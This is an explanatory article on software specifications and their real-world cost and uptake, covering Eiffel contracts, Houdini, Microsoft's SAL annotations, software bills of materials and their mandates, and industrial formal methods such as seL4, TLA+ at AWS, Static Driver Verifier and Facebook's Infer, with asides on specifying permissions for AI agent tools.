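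The new contracts took about a person-month to write and another person-week to test and adjust. Polikarpova and colleagues report about four faults found per person-day, but that figure includes faults that the old contracts also revealed. Counting only the 62 new faults, the rate is between two and three per person-day. That is still far higher than Lillibridge's rate with ESC/Java, which was half a dozen errors in three weeks.

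Pearce disputes the conclusion that strong specifications take only moderate effort, having found simple ones easy to write and more complete ones considerably harder. The choice of code may explain the disagreement. A list has an obvious mathematical description, a sequence of elements, and Polikarpova and colleagues had built a library of such descriptions. They also had a bachelor's student apply the method to nine C# classes. The student spent 8 hours learning it and about 50 writing the contracts. Testing then revealed nine faults, though the code's original developers did not confirm them. These classes were also lists, heaps and trees, and a routine that drafts a reply to a customer has no comparable mathematical description.

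### Annotations that only the prover needs

Proving a program correct for every input takes many more annotations than writing strong contracts for testing, which only have to distinguish right results from wrong ones. *Formal Specifications Investigated* (Lathouwers and Huisman, 2022) classified 4,610 annotations in Java programs, each proved correct by one of five automatic verifiers. The programs had 1.34 annotations per line of code, roughly a hundred times the density in Schiller's C# projects, although the two studies counted differently.

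Of these annotations, 23.7 per cent served only to help the prover, for example by tracking extra values that the program itself never uses. The share varied by verifier, from 5.5 per cent for Krakatoa to 29.7 per cent for Verifast. Lathouwers and Huisman expect it to be between 9 and 22 per cent for a typical program. But their category excludes loop invariants, which programmers also write largely to help the prover and which made up another 16.2 per cent. With these included, about 40 per cent of the annotations did little to specify what the program should do.

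Conditions on all elements of a collection are almost unknown in everyday contracts, but they are expected to make up 8 to 18 per cent of the annotations in a verified program. Most of the verified programs studied were small examples supplied with the verifiers, so commercial code could need a different mix of annotations.

### Houdini: guessing annotations and refuting the wrong ones

Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, describe a tool that writes ESC/Java's annotations by trial and error:

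1. Houdini inserts a large number of guesses into the program, such as "this argument is never null" or "this number is at least zero".
2. It runs ESC/Java, which reports every guess that it can't confirm.
3. Houdini deletes those guesses and runs ESC/Java again, because some of the remaining guesses may have depended on them.
4. When a run refutes nothing more, Houdini shows the user the remaining warnings about possible crashes.

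Suppose `withdraw` passes its account to a second routine, `log`, and Houdini guesses that neither routine ever receives a null account. A caller elsewhere may pass null to `withdraw`. In the first round, ESC/Java refutes the guess about `withdraw` but not the guess about `log`, because it checks the call to `log` on the assumption that `withdraw` received a non-null account. The second round no longer makes that assumption, so ESC/Java refutes the guess about `log` too. Each round except the last removes at least one guess, so the process always ends. It leaves the largest set of guesses that ESC/Java can confirm together.

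Flanagan and Leino tried Houdini on four programs that people were already using or had tested:

| Program | Lines | Warnings without annotations | Warnings after Houdini | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java2Html | 500 | 56 | 11 | 4 errors |
| WebSampler | 2,000 | 252 | 41 | 3 errors |
| PachyClient | 11,000 | 1,250 | 545 | 2 weaknesses, from about a dozen warnings inspected |
| Cobalt | 36,000 | 3,615 | 774 | 3 errors, from 100 warnings inspected |

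Houdini couldn't examine the libraries that Cobalt used, so the Cobalt figures depend on what it assumed about them. The figures in the table come from optimistic assumptions, for example that a library never returns null. With pessimistic assumptions, 2,037 warnings remained instead of 774. Flanagan and Leino preferred the optimistic default because they considered it more useful for the effort required, although it can hide real errors.

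Houdini made 25,703 guesses about Cobalt and kept 31 per cent of them. It kept 79 per cent of its guesses that a value is never null. The conditions that developers most often write by hand are therefore also among the easiest to infer. Similarly, Pyright could infer a type in most of the places where Python programmers had written one.

Inspecting 100 of the remaining warnings for Cobalt took nine hours, or three hours for each error found, and the Houdini run itself took 62 hours. Houdini also never guessed "either this or that" conditions. More fundamentally, any tool that infers specifications from code can only describe what the code does. If `withdraw` always deducts the amount twice, the tool can at best infer that the balance falls by twice the amount.

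### Microsoft's buffer annotations

A C program stores data such as text in a stretch of memory called a buffer. If it writes past the end of the buffer, it overwrites whatever lies beyond, and attackers can use such an overflow to take control of the program. C doesn't record how large a buffer is, so Microsoft created an annotation language called SAL. For each buffer a function receives or returns, developers can use SAL to state whether the function reads or writes it, how large it must be and whether it may be null. In a function that copies text, for example, they might annotate the destination as having room for `size` characters. A checker can then examine each caller separately.

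*Modular Checking for Buffer Overflows in the Large* (Hackett, Das and colleagues, 2005) reports that developers of a large Microsoft product had added over 400,000 of these annotations, including more than 150,000 suggested by an inference tool. They had also fixed over 3,000 potential overflows.

The language was deliberately small. Its designers combined a few terms into 120 ready-made annotations for common cases and kept a more general notation for the rest. The simplest annotation, `in`, which marks a single item that the function only reads, accounted for 58 per cent of all uses. Hackett and colleagues compare the effort of annotating new code to the effort of adding types.

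SAL could not describe some functions safely. C's `strcpy`, for example, copies text of any length into a buffer without being given the buffer's size. Microsoft removed calls to such functions from the code instead of extending SAL to cover them. An agent's tool that runs any command it receives has a similar problem, since no short annotation can describe what it will do.

The inference tool was right about 97 per cent of the time on whether a function reads or writes a buffer and whether the buffer may be null, but only 72 per cent of the time on buffer sizes. Developers could inspect its suggestions before inserting them. The checker ran on every developer's machine. In code with few annotations, it reported only the problems most likely to be real, so it missed some overflows but avoided the many false alarms that ESC/Java gave newcomers. Developers had to annotate new code fully and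 fix the most certain warnings before submitting it.

Slides by Das (2006), in *Formal Specifications*, give later figures for Windows Vista, which is probably the same product. Microsoft required annotations on 100,000 parameters through which functions could write text. Tools supplied four in ten of these annotations, and one overflow was found for every 20 annotations. Lillibridge's work with ESC/Java had found about one error for every 470 annotations. Across Windows Vista, developers annotated more than 500,000 parameters and fixed more than 20,000 bugs, which seem to include bugs other than overflows.

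Das and Hackett et al. were reporting on their own system and don't say how many of the bugs ordinary testing would have caught. But a plausible explanation for the one-in-20 rate is that Microsoft imposed the requirement where overflows were most likely. Developers elsewhere had to find the time themselves. *Experiences with SAL/PREfast*, a guide to using SAL with one of Microsoft's checkers, recommends allowing at least a couple of weeks for any reasonably large project. It describes the documentation as confusing but says the work should be worthwhile.

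### Which contracts lasted

Microsoft does not support Code Contracts in .NET 5 or later. Its documentation instead recommends nullable reference types, a C# feature with which programmers mark the values that may be null and the compiler warns about unsafe uses. Null checks, which made up most contracts, thus moved into the type system, where references are treated as non-null by default. Eiffel also added types that exclude null by default. C#'s type system has no direct replacement for the more expressive part of the Code Contracts library.

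C++ has taken longer to adopt contracts. Its standards committee removed a first design from C++20 in 2019 and voted a new one into the draft of C++26 in February 2025. The new design has preconditions, postconditions and assertions within a routine, but no class invariants. Developers choose, when they build a program, whether it checks these conditions and whether a failure stops it or only produces a report, so a contract written in the code may not be enforced.

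Windows and the C# projects differed in more than the size of the annotation language. Microsoft supplied inference and a checker, and refused code that lacked annotations. In the decision rule, the small vocabulary and the inference tool lowered *c*, the quick warnings raised *b*, and the rule on submitting code added *r*. No study separates these effects. Schiller's two developers had one-click suggestions but no requirement, and they kept writing null checks, which suggests that making annotations easier to write would not have produced the Windows result on its own.

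The EiffelBase experiment shows that a richer language can help find twice as many faults when skilled people spend a month using it. Developers can't be relied on to do that much skilled work voluntarily. For agent tools, it would be more realistic to require a few fixed annotations where a mistake does the most damage, as Microsoft did with writable text buffers. The obvious candidates are tools that send data out or make irreversible changes.

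## Software bills of materials: specifications required by buyers and law

Microsoft could refuse code without buffer annotations because its own employees wrote the code. Governments and large customers have tried to get a simpler specification, the software bill of materials (SBOM), from suppliers they don't control. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and it doesn't cover what the software may do. Developers build most programs partly from components that other people wrote, and those components contain further components, so buyers often don't know what they have installed. Because programs can produce an SBOM automatically, SBOMs show what a mandate achieves when the specification takes almost no effort to write.

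### The fields and the question they answer

In May 2021, US Executive Order 14028 gave the Commerce Department 60 days to define the minimum contents of an SBOM. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set out seven data fields in *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021). The table shows these fields filled in for an imaginary clinic booking system whose web framework includes a logging library.

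| Field | What it records | Booking system | Web framework | Logging library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who makes the component | Harbour Software | Pagelight project | Logwell project |
| Component name | The maker's name for it | `booking` | `pagelight` | `logwell` |
| Version | Which release it is | 3.1.0 | 5.2.0 | 2.14.0 |
| Other unique identifiers | A key for looking it up in databases | `pkg:generic/booking@3.1.0` | `pkg:npm/pagelight@5.2.0` | `pkg:npm/logwell@2.14.0` |
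| Dependency relationship | Which component includes which | Includes `pagelight` | Includes `logwell` | Includes nothing |
| Author of SBOM data | Who compiled the entry | Harbour Software | Harbour Software | Harbour Software |
| Timestamp | When the author compiled it | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 |

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in every version of `logwell` before 2.15.0, and a hospital wants to know which of its products contain it. A program can answer in three steps:

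1. Search the hospital's SBOMs for the identifier `pkg:npm/logwell`.
2. Keep the entries with a version below 2.15.0.
3. Follow the dependency relationships from each remaining entry up to a product.

The search finds the booking system, which contains the flawed library because `pagelight` includes it. The hospital can then disconnect the system or ask Harbour Software for a fix. Without an SBOM, it would have to wait for Harbour, whose developers chose `pagelight` and may not know that `logwell` came with it.

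When a software bill of materials omits a component's version, searches for its known vulnerabilities are less precise. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) looked up the Python component `setuptools` in a public vulnerability database. The search returned two known vulnerabilities when they gave the exact version and six when they left it out, and a buyer couldn't tell which of the six mattered.

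The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if their SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. This default is permissive, like treating an unflagged tool as internal, and is safe only if the SBOM lists every component.

### The 2026 revision

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* replaced the NTIA list on 29 July 2026, with the support of agencies in 13 other countries. It has 17 fields, ten of them new. Three of the new fields record a component's licence, its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the component's file) and the method used to compute the hash. The other seven record the SBOM's version, its author's digital signature, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that generated it, and whether the tool ran before, during or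 after the software's build.

CISA also broadened the definition of a complete SBOM, which should now list components at every level, whereas the 2021 version covered only top-level ones. An author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld. A simple safety flag on an agent's tool has no such option, so a reader can't tell whether it means the tool is safe or that nobody checked.

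"Supplier name" became "component producer", because people had disagreed about whether a company that merely distributes a component counts as its supplier.

### Where the mandates stand

The US government never required an SBOM from all its suppliers. A 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-22-18, told agencies to collect a form in which software producers attested that they followed secure development practices. Each agency could decide whether to also ask for an SBOM. The Trump administration dropped a plan to add the form to the general federal purchasing rules, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

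On 23 January 2026 the administration withdrew the memorandum itself. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) criticised its "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and told agencies to set requirements according to their own risks. Agencies may still require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. Contractors for the Golden Dome missile-defence programme, for example, will need to document components throughout their supply chains, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025). CISA's new list doesn't replace the memorandum, because CISA describes it as guidance that creates no new requirements.

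The rule for medical devices is stricter. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable devices to include an SBOM when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a device. The 2021 fields became the reference point for the FDA's guidance, according to FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements*.

The broadest SBOM mandate, in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, has yet to take effect. The EU adopted the Act in October 2024, and it covers nearly all products with digital elements sold in the EU. Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and meet most other duties, including the SBOM, from 11 December 2027. They must put the SBOM in their technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see, but they don't have to publish it or give it to customers. The Act requires the SBOM to cover only top-level components,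 so an SBOM could satisfy EU law and still fall short of CISA's list.

### Why two generators disagree

Software tools generate nearly all SBOMs from files in the project, mainly manifests and lockfiles. A manifest lists the components the developers chose, often with a range of acceptable versions. The program that installs the components creates the lockfile, which records the exact version of every component, including those that other components depend on.

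Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three widely used generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They created a fresh lockfile for each project and measured how many of its components each SBOM listed:

| Generator | JavaScript, with lockfiles | Rust, with lockfiles | Rust, manifest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | 3.2% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | Empty SBOM |
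| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | Empty SBOM |

Much of the difference in JavaScript comes from development dependencies, components such as testing tools that developers use but don't ship. For one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components that ship and none of the 4,930 development dependencies. For another, which used a different installation program, it listed both kinds in full. Trivy is supposed to omit development dependencies, but a bug makes it remove some of them while keeping the components inside them. Even cdxgen missed a few components, because it skips any folder named `examples`.

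Leaving out development dependencies can be reasonable, because a hospital doesn't run Harbour's testing tools. But attackers have targeted developers through such tools, so Harbour itself needs them on the list. Prado and colleagues argue that both kinds of SBOM are useful and blame the confusion on the two main data formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, which define how to describe a component but not which components to include.

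Generators also give the same component different names. In one project, the developers had installed `@hot-loader/react-dom` under the shorter alias `react-dom`. Syft reported the real name, while Trivy and cdxgen reported the alias. Someone checking whether the project was exposed to a flaw in `@hot-loader/react-dom` would find that name only in Syft's SBOM.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, compared six generators on 3,287 projects in C and C++, Java and Python. For two generators that list the sets of components *A* and *B*, they defined agreement as

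number of matching components ÷ the larger of |*A*| and |*B*|.

If one generator lists 100 components and another lists 40, and 30 appear in both lists, their agreement is 30 per cent. Agreement across all pairs of generators averaged 7.8 per cent for C and C++, 10.1 per cent for Python and 12.8 per cent for Java. The best pair, Syft and cdxgen on Java, reached 63.9 per cent.

ScanCode, one of the six, lowers these averages unfairly because its SBOMs for a sample of 100 Python projects listed only the project itself or ScanCode. Excluding it raises the averages only to between 10 and 16 per cent. Wang and colleagues repeated the test a year later with new versions of all six tools and found no improvement. On average, only about half of the components matched between a generator's old and new versions, so a company that updates its generator may see components appear in or vanish from its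 SBOMs even when its software hasn't changed.

### Complete fields and correct fields

Low agreement shows that some of the lists are wrong or incomplete, but not which ones. Bhuiyan and colleagues therefore worked out the true components of 600 projects by installing them or reading their lockfiles. In Java, Microsoft's generator found 98 per cent of the components and GitHub's found 38 per cent. In JavaScript, GitHub's found 87 per cent and Microsoft's found 80. In Python, no generator found more than 66 per cent, and on average fewer than half of the components each one listed were actually in the project. A buyer would need to know the programming language and the generator before deciding how far to trust an SBOM.

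CISA is more optimistic, explaining in its revision that technology has improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The tests by Bhuiyan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues contradict this, at least for SBOMs that free tools generate from source code. Suppliers that generate SBOMs during their own builds and check them before delivery may produce more accurate ones.

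Bhuiyan and colleagues also checked whether 10,000 SBOMs generated by GitHub, 1,000 for each of ten programming languages, had all seven fields from 2021. None did, because every one lacked the supplier name. The only other gaps were in component versions. If the supplier field is ignored, about 77 per cent of the SBOMs pass, from 30 per cent for Python to 99 per cent for Swift.

In tests by Prado and colleagues, cdxgen, Syft and Trivy didn't fill the supplier field either, even though it had been part of the US minimum for five years. Wang and colleagues offer a good explanation. Generators fill the fields they can extract from a project's files, such as names and versions. Those files often don't include the supplier's name, so someone has to look it up or provide it.

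Microsoft's generator fills the supplier field for 62 per cent of the Python components in Wang and colleagues' main test. But on their sample of 100 hand-checked Python projects, it scored under 10 per cent for the accuracy of supplier names. A rule that only checks whether the field is empty would favour this generator over one that leaves the field blank, even though a blank field would not mislead anyone.

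### How many projects publish an SBOM

Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, searched the code and latest releases of 26,823 repositories, most of them popular. They excluded SBOMs that served only as test data or came with a third-party component. Only 152 repositories, or 0.6 per cent, had an SBOM that the project made for security or legal reasons.

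These SBOMs scored an average of 7.07 out of 10 on an automatic quality check. The check tests whether an SBOM has the right fields in the right form, so an SBOM that omits half of the components can still score well.

*Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) reports 78,612 different SBOM files spread across more than 94 million public repositories. This is weak evidence of far wider adoption, because each file appears in about 1,200 repositories on average. Most of the copies probably arrived when developers copied a whole project or bundled a component that already had an SBOM, and most of those developers may not have known the file was there.

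Counting files can also miss projects that use SBOMs, because GitHub can generate one on request and a project may see no reason to store a copy. Most open-source projects don't sell to governments or make medical devices, so the 0.6 per cent figure shows how rarely developers publish SBOMs when nobody requires them to. It doesn't measure how well mandates work.

### Who reads them

Producing a specification and using it are separate jobs, usually done by different people. Harbour produces the SBOM once for each release, with a tool that takes minutes. The hospital has to collect SBOMs from all its suppliers, keep them up to date, match them against a vulnerability database and have staff who can act on the results. In the decision rule, automatic generation makes *c* so small for the supplier that it will produce a file even under a weak requirement, but it reduces the hospital's work much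 less.

There is little evidence about how SBOMs are used. Soeiro and colleagues cite a 2022 Linux Foundation survey in which 20 per cent of organisations produced SBOMs and 40 per cent used them in production. The figures are self-reported, and "used" could mean anything from a daily automatic search to a file stored with the contract. Xia and colleagues' 2023 study drew on 17 interviews and 65 survey responses, which can show what practitioners think but are too few to estimate how many recipients use SBOMs.

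At least some people read SBOMs. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites an analysis of 4,786 GitHub discussions in which developers widely complained of incomplete and inaccurate SBOMs. None of this work measures how many buyers searched their SBOMs after a serious flaw became public, or how much sooner they fixed it.

Supporters of SBOMs usually point to Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. Novikov and colleagues write that organisations with SBOMs could quickly determine whether they had the flawed version, and CISA says that SBOMs significantly improve response times. Both claims are plausible, since the search in the hospital example takes seconds. But neither Novikov and colleagues nor CISA name an organisation that responded faster or give a figure for the time saved.

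Supporters can also reply that an incomplete SBOM is better than none. NTIA took this view in 2021, writing that "starting today is better than waiting for perfection". If a search of the hospital's SBOMs finds a flawed version of `logwell`, they are right, because the hospital has good reason to investigate however many other components are missing. But an incomplete SBOM is no better than none if the hospital takes a search that finds nothing as proof of safety. GitHub's generator missed 62 per cent of the Java components in Bhuiyan and colleagues' test. If its omissions were random, a search of its SBOMs would miss a flawed Java library more often than it found one.

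Mandates and free generators have made SBOMs easy to obtain but not reliable, and nobody has shown that most recipients use them. The mandates have also been weak. The US form asked suppliers to vouch for their own practices, and the EU requirement is a year away. Microsoft's requirement for buffer annotations worked better, probably because a checker compared the annotations with the code and warned the developers who wrote them. A similar SBOM mandate would have the buyer or regulator generate a second SBOM from the delivered software and ask the supplier to explain the differences.

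### Ingredients and intentions

Such a comparison is possible because an SBOM describes components that already exist in the software, and a good enough tool can find them whether or not the supplier cooperates. Prado and colleagues could score the generators only because the lockfiles listed the correct components.

Part of a safety specification for an agent is similar to a software bill of materials. A program can read an agent's configuration and list every MCP server and tool connected to it, with versions, so developers wouldn't have to write this part. If someone discovered that a particular server leaks data, a company could use the list to find which of its agents use that server.

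The company decides whether an agent may send a customer's address to a delivery firm, and no lockfile records that decision. An agent's logs may show that it has sent addresses to delivery firms a thousand times, even if the company never approved this. A generator that inferred permissions from those logs would then write a rule allowing the leak.

Safety flags on tools fall in between, since a program could check some of them by running the tool. Some directories of agent tools already reject tools without flags. If they check only that the flags are present, experience with the supplier field suggests that developers or their software will fill them in, sometimes with guesses.

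## Formal methods in industry: full specifications for a few components

A tool can list an agent's parts, but somebody has to state what the agent may do with them. Formal methods are the most demanding way to do this. An engineer describes a program or design mathematically, and software checks it against that description, ideally for every possible case. Companies rarely ask ordinary developers to do this. Those that have benefited from formal methods limited how much specification had to be written by specifying a single critical component, describing a design instead of its code, or having a few specialists write rules for everyone else's programs.

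### seL4: one small program, proved correct

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the machine can reach. The research group Trustworthy Systems specified how the kernel should behave and then proved that its C code does only what the specification allows. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked each step.

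The group first completed the proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, it covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the machine. The same source puts the proof at 200,000 lines and the whole project, including design and new research tools, at about 25 person-years. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) objects that such totals include automatically generated proofs and reusable libraries. Excluding these, it counts 11 person-years and 165,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code and 4,900 lines of specification.

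The verification exposed 144 bugs, about one per person-month of work. Testing Eiffel's library against strong contracts had revealed faults faster, at two or three per day, but testing leaves an unknown number of faults behind. The proof rules out every departure from the specification in the code it covers, provided that the hardware and the unverified parts work correctly.

The amount of work a proof takes depends more on what the specification requires than on how long the code is. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification only requires the result to be a list of integers, have the same length as the input and be in increasing order, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. A fourth condition, that every number in the result must come from the input, excludes that function but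 still allows [1, 0, 1] to become [0, 0, 1]. The specification describes sorting only with a fifth condition, that each number occurs as often as it did in the input. Each added condition requires more proof, even though the code stays the same.

Matichuk and colleagues, whose 2015 study the article cites, found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement to be proved. A specification of length *S* then needs a proof of roughly *cS*² lines, where *c* is a constant, so doubling the specification quadruples the proof. Dividing the system into *k* independent parts of equal size would reduce the total to

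*k* × *c*(*S*/*k*)² = *cS*²/*k*.

Because the size of a proof grows with the square of the system's size, splitting a system into four equal parts would cut the total proof to a quarter. The real saving is smaller because somebody also has to prove that the parts work together, and seL4's parts are too interdependent to separate. Still, this growth explains why companies reserve full proof for small components.

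### TLA+ at Amazon: searching a design for errors

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, stores customers' data on many machines, any of which can fail. Its engineers worried about design errors, which remain even when the code follows the design perfectly. Since 2011 they have described designs in TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ specification defines the steps a system can take and the properties it must keep. A program called a model checker tries every possible sequence of steps, usually for a small version of the system, and reports any that breaks a property.

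Suppose a design keeps each record on machines A and B and confirms a customer's order as soon as A has stored it. The model checker would find that A can confirm the order and then fail before B receives a copy, so that B takes over without the order. An engineer would probably notice this without help. In Amazon's database DynamoDB, however, one bug that could lose data took at least 35 steps to expose. Extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed it.

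Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, list what engineers gained from six specifications:

| Service | What the engineers specified | Lines | What the checker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
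| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (disk storage) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | No bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Replication after failures | 318 | 1 bug |

In total, the engineers found ten bugs in the original designs with about 3,000 lines of specification. The checker missed a bug in the lock manager's data structure because the engineers had specified what the system must never do but had not used the checker to test whether the system would always make progress.

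*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) reports that seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Engineers at all levels learned it and got useful results in two to three weeks, some in their spare time. One engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found the bug in seconds and then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed didn't work.

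The AWS team also tried to make TLA+ seem less difficult. When they presented it to colleagues, they called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof".

Two to three weeks was probably optimistic for the average developer, since many of the first users had volunteered. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once it spread beyond the first teams. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) found that use had surged since 2015, but that the steep learning curve and the difficulty of choosing what to leave out of a model held it back. Because its engineers struggled with TLA+, AWS turned to P, a language from 2013 that AWS has developed since 2019. In P, engineers describe a system as a set of communicating state machines,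 which is closer to how they already think about their services.

When engineers first hear about TLA+, they usually ask how anyone knows that the code follows the verified design. In 2015 the AWS team answered that nobody knew. Since 2023, AWS has had a tool called PObserve that checks logs from a running system against the system's specification in the P language. Agent platforms could check logs of tool calls in the same way, though this would detect a leaked record only after the leak had happened.

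AWS also uses methods that need less specification or none. In property-based testing, a developer states a condition that should always hold, and a program looks for inputs that break it. Deterministic simulation runs a whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls timing and message order, so engineers can reproduce rare failures. To test a version of its Aurora database that spreads data over many machines, AWS used the older, ordinary version as the specification instead of writing one. It generated random queries and compared the two versions' answers.

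Brooker and Desai reserve full proof for critical security boundaries, such as the one between a customer's virtual machine and its host computer, and for the permission language Cedar. They justify the effort of writing a specification partly by reusing it to check a design, test the code and monitor the running system. A specification can also bring in money directly. By modelling how Aurora commits a transaction, engineers found a way to cut the network round trips from two to one and a half.

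### Static Driver Verifier: one rule for thousands of programs

Windows operates printers, network cards and other hardware through programs called device drivers. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that driver bugs caused 85 per cent of Windows XP's crashes. Hardware makers write many of the drivers, so Microsoft could not require annotations as easily as it had required buffer annotations from its own developers. But it could write down how every driver must use Windows. The resulting tool, Static Driver Verifier (SDV), is described in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*.

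One of its rules concerns a lock that keeps two parts of the system from changing the same data at once. A driver must acquire and release the lock alternately. In simplified form:

```
start:       the lock is free
on acquire:  if the lock is held, report an error; otherwise mark it held
on release:  if the lock is free, report an error; otherwise mark it free
```

To check a driver, SDV builds a simplified copy that keeps the order of the driver's steps but at first records only whether the lock is held. Suppose the driver acquires the lock if `x > 0`, does some work that leaves `x` alone, and then releases the lock if `x > 0`. The copy ignores `x`, so SDV finds a path that skips the acquire but still performs the release, which releases a lock that isn't held. SDV then checks whether the real driver could follow that path and finds that it couldn't, because `x` would have to be both positive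 and not positive. SDV changes the copy to also record whether `x > 0` and searches again, and this time the driver passes. The process could in theory go on forever, but it gave a definite answer in over 96 per cent of cases on large classes of drivers.

To use Static Driver Verifier (SDV), a driver's developer supplies only the script that builds the driver. Microsoft's engineers did the rest, including writing simplified stand-ins for the parts of Windows that drivers call. Early on, a senior manager said that writing the rules took a PhD. After the SDV team produced guidelines, software engineers and interns with no background in formal verification wrote or revised about 150 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran SDV after all its other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. About 90 per cent of the bugs SDV reported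 in an older type of driver were real, as were 98 per cent of those in a newer type.

The test for whether an annotation is worth writing changes for a rule that is written centrally and applied to many programs. If a rule takes effort *c* to write and brings an average benefit *b* in each of *n* programs, it is worth writing when *nb* > *c*. Two weeks of work on a rule would be hard to justify for a single driver but easy to justify for thousands. Microsoft also benefited from every crash the rules prevented, no matter who had written the driver.

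Central rules work for drivers because all drivers call the same Windows functions, and `KeAcquireSpinLock` does the same thing in each. Agent tools have no shared set of functions. One server may send data out through `send_email` and another through `post_update`, so a rule about sending data out can't cover both unless they are marked as the same kind of tool. A single flag could mark them, and a specialist could then write the rule once for every agent.

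Microsoft has since retired SDV. Its *SDV Deprecation Announcement* says the company will concentrate on CodeQL, a tool that treats code as a database and lets developers write queries about it. CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project but can't read SDV's rules, so engineers have to rewrite any they want to keep. Microsoft now requires CodeQL results for driver certification, so many drivers are still checked against central rules, though some of SDV's rules may be lost.

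### Infer and Zoncolan: when developers see a warning

Infer, Facebook's checker for its mobile apps and part of its server code, looks mainly for errors that would be wrong in any program, such as using a null value as if it were an object, so nobody has to specify them for each app. It also works out the contracts that ESC/Java's users had to write. It infers an approximate precondition and postcondition for each procedure and uses them to check the procedure's callers. In the encryption library OpenSSL, for example, it inferred that a function could return null because of a value several calls further down, and it warned about code that used the result without checking for null. According to a talk at an @Scale conference, Infer also stores these contracts, which makes it fast enough to run on every code change.

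The timing of the warnings mattered a great deal. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how Infer's developers first ran it every night on the whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none. The team then ran the same analysis on each change and posted its reports as comments during code review. The rate of false alarms was the same, but programmers fixed over 70 per cent of the reports.

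The nightly trial was small and uncontrolled, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Facebook's programmers explained that a report about old code forced them to drop their current work and recall a different problem, which might not be theirs. During code review, they were already thinking about the code. Meta's coding agents likewise responded best to a type checker that ran after every edit. A warning about an unflagged tool would probably help most when a developer connects the tool to an agent.

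Between 2014 and 2019, Facebook's programmers resolved over 100,000 of Infer's reports. Infer's developers made compromises to achieve this. For example, when engineers needed help finding data races (errors in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the wrong moment), the developers dropped their plan to prove that a program had none. They built a simpler checker that needed no annotations about which lock protects which data, and programmers used it to make over 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018.

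Security errors require more human judgment, because an operation can be harmless with one input and dangerous with another. Facebook's Zoncolan tracks untrusted data, such as text typed by a user, and warns if that data can reach a sensitive operation. In one example, an attacker could enter `../../users/delete_user/` as the identifier of a new group member, and submitting the form would delete a user's account. The Zoncolan team and Facebook's security engineers developed the rules together, starting from past severe bugs, and applied them to over 100 million lines of code. Zoncolan detected 43.3 per cent of the severe security bugs that Facebook found, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers.

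Facebook also kept most of Zoncolan's false alarms away from ordinary programmers. The most reliable categories of warning went to the programmer who made the change, less certain ones to a security engineer on duty, and the rest waited for specialists reviewing the whole codebase. These specialists tolerated more false alarms because looking for security bugs was their job.

### Why formal methods remain rare

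In a 2020 survey, 130 experts identified barriers to using formal methods in industry. The most common were that engineers lacked training (71.5 per cent), that academic tools had limitations and no professional maintenance (66.9 per cent), that formal methods did not fit companies' design processes (66.9 per cent) and that they were hard to learn (63.8 per cent). Only 26.9 per cent chose high cost without an immediate benefit. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) repeats the four main barriers and adds poor documentation and terms that differ between tools.

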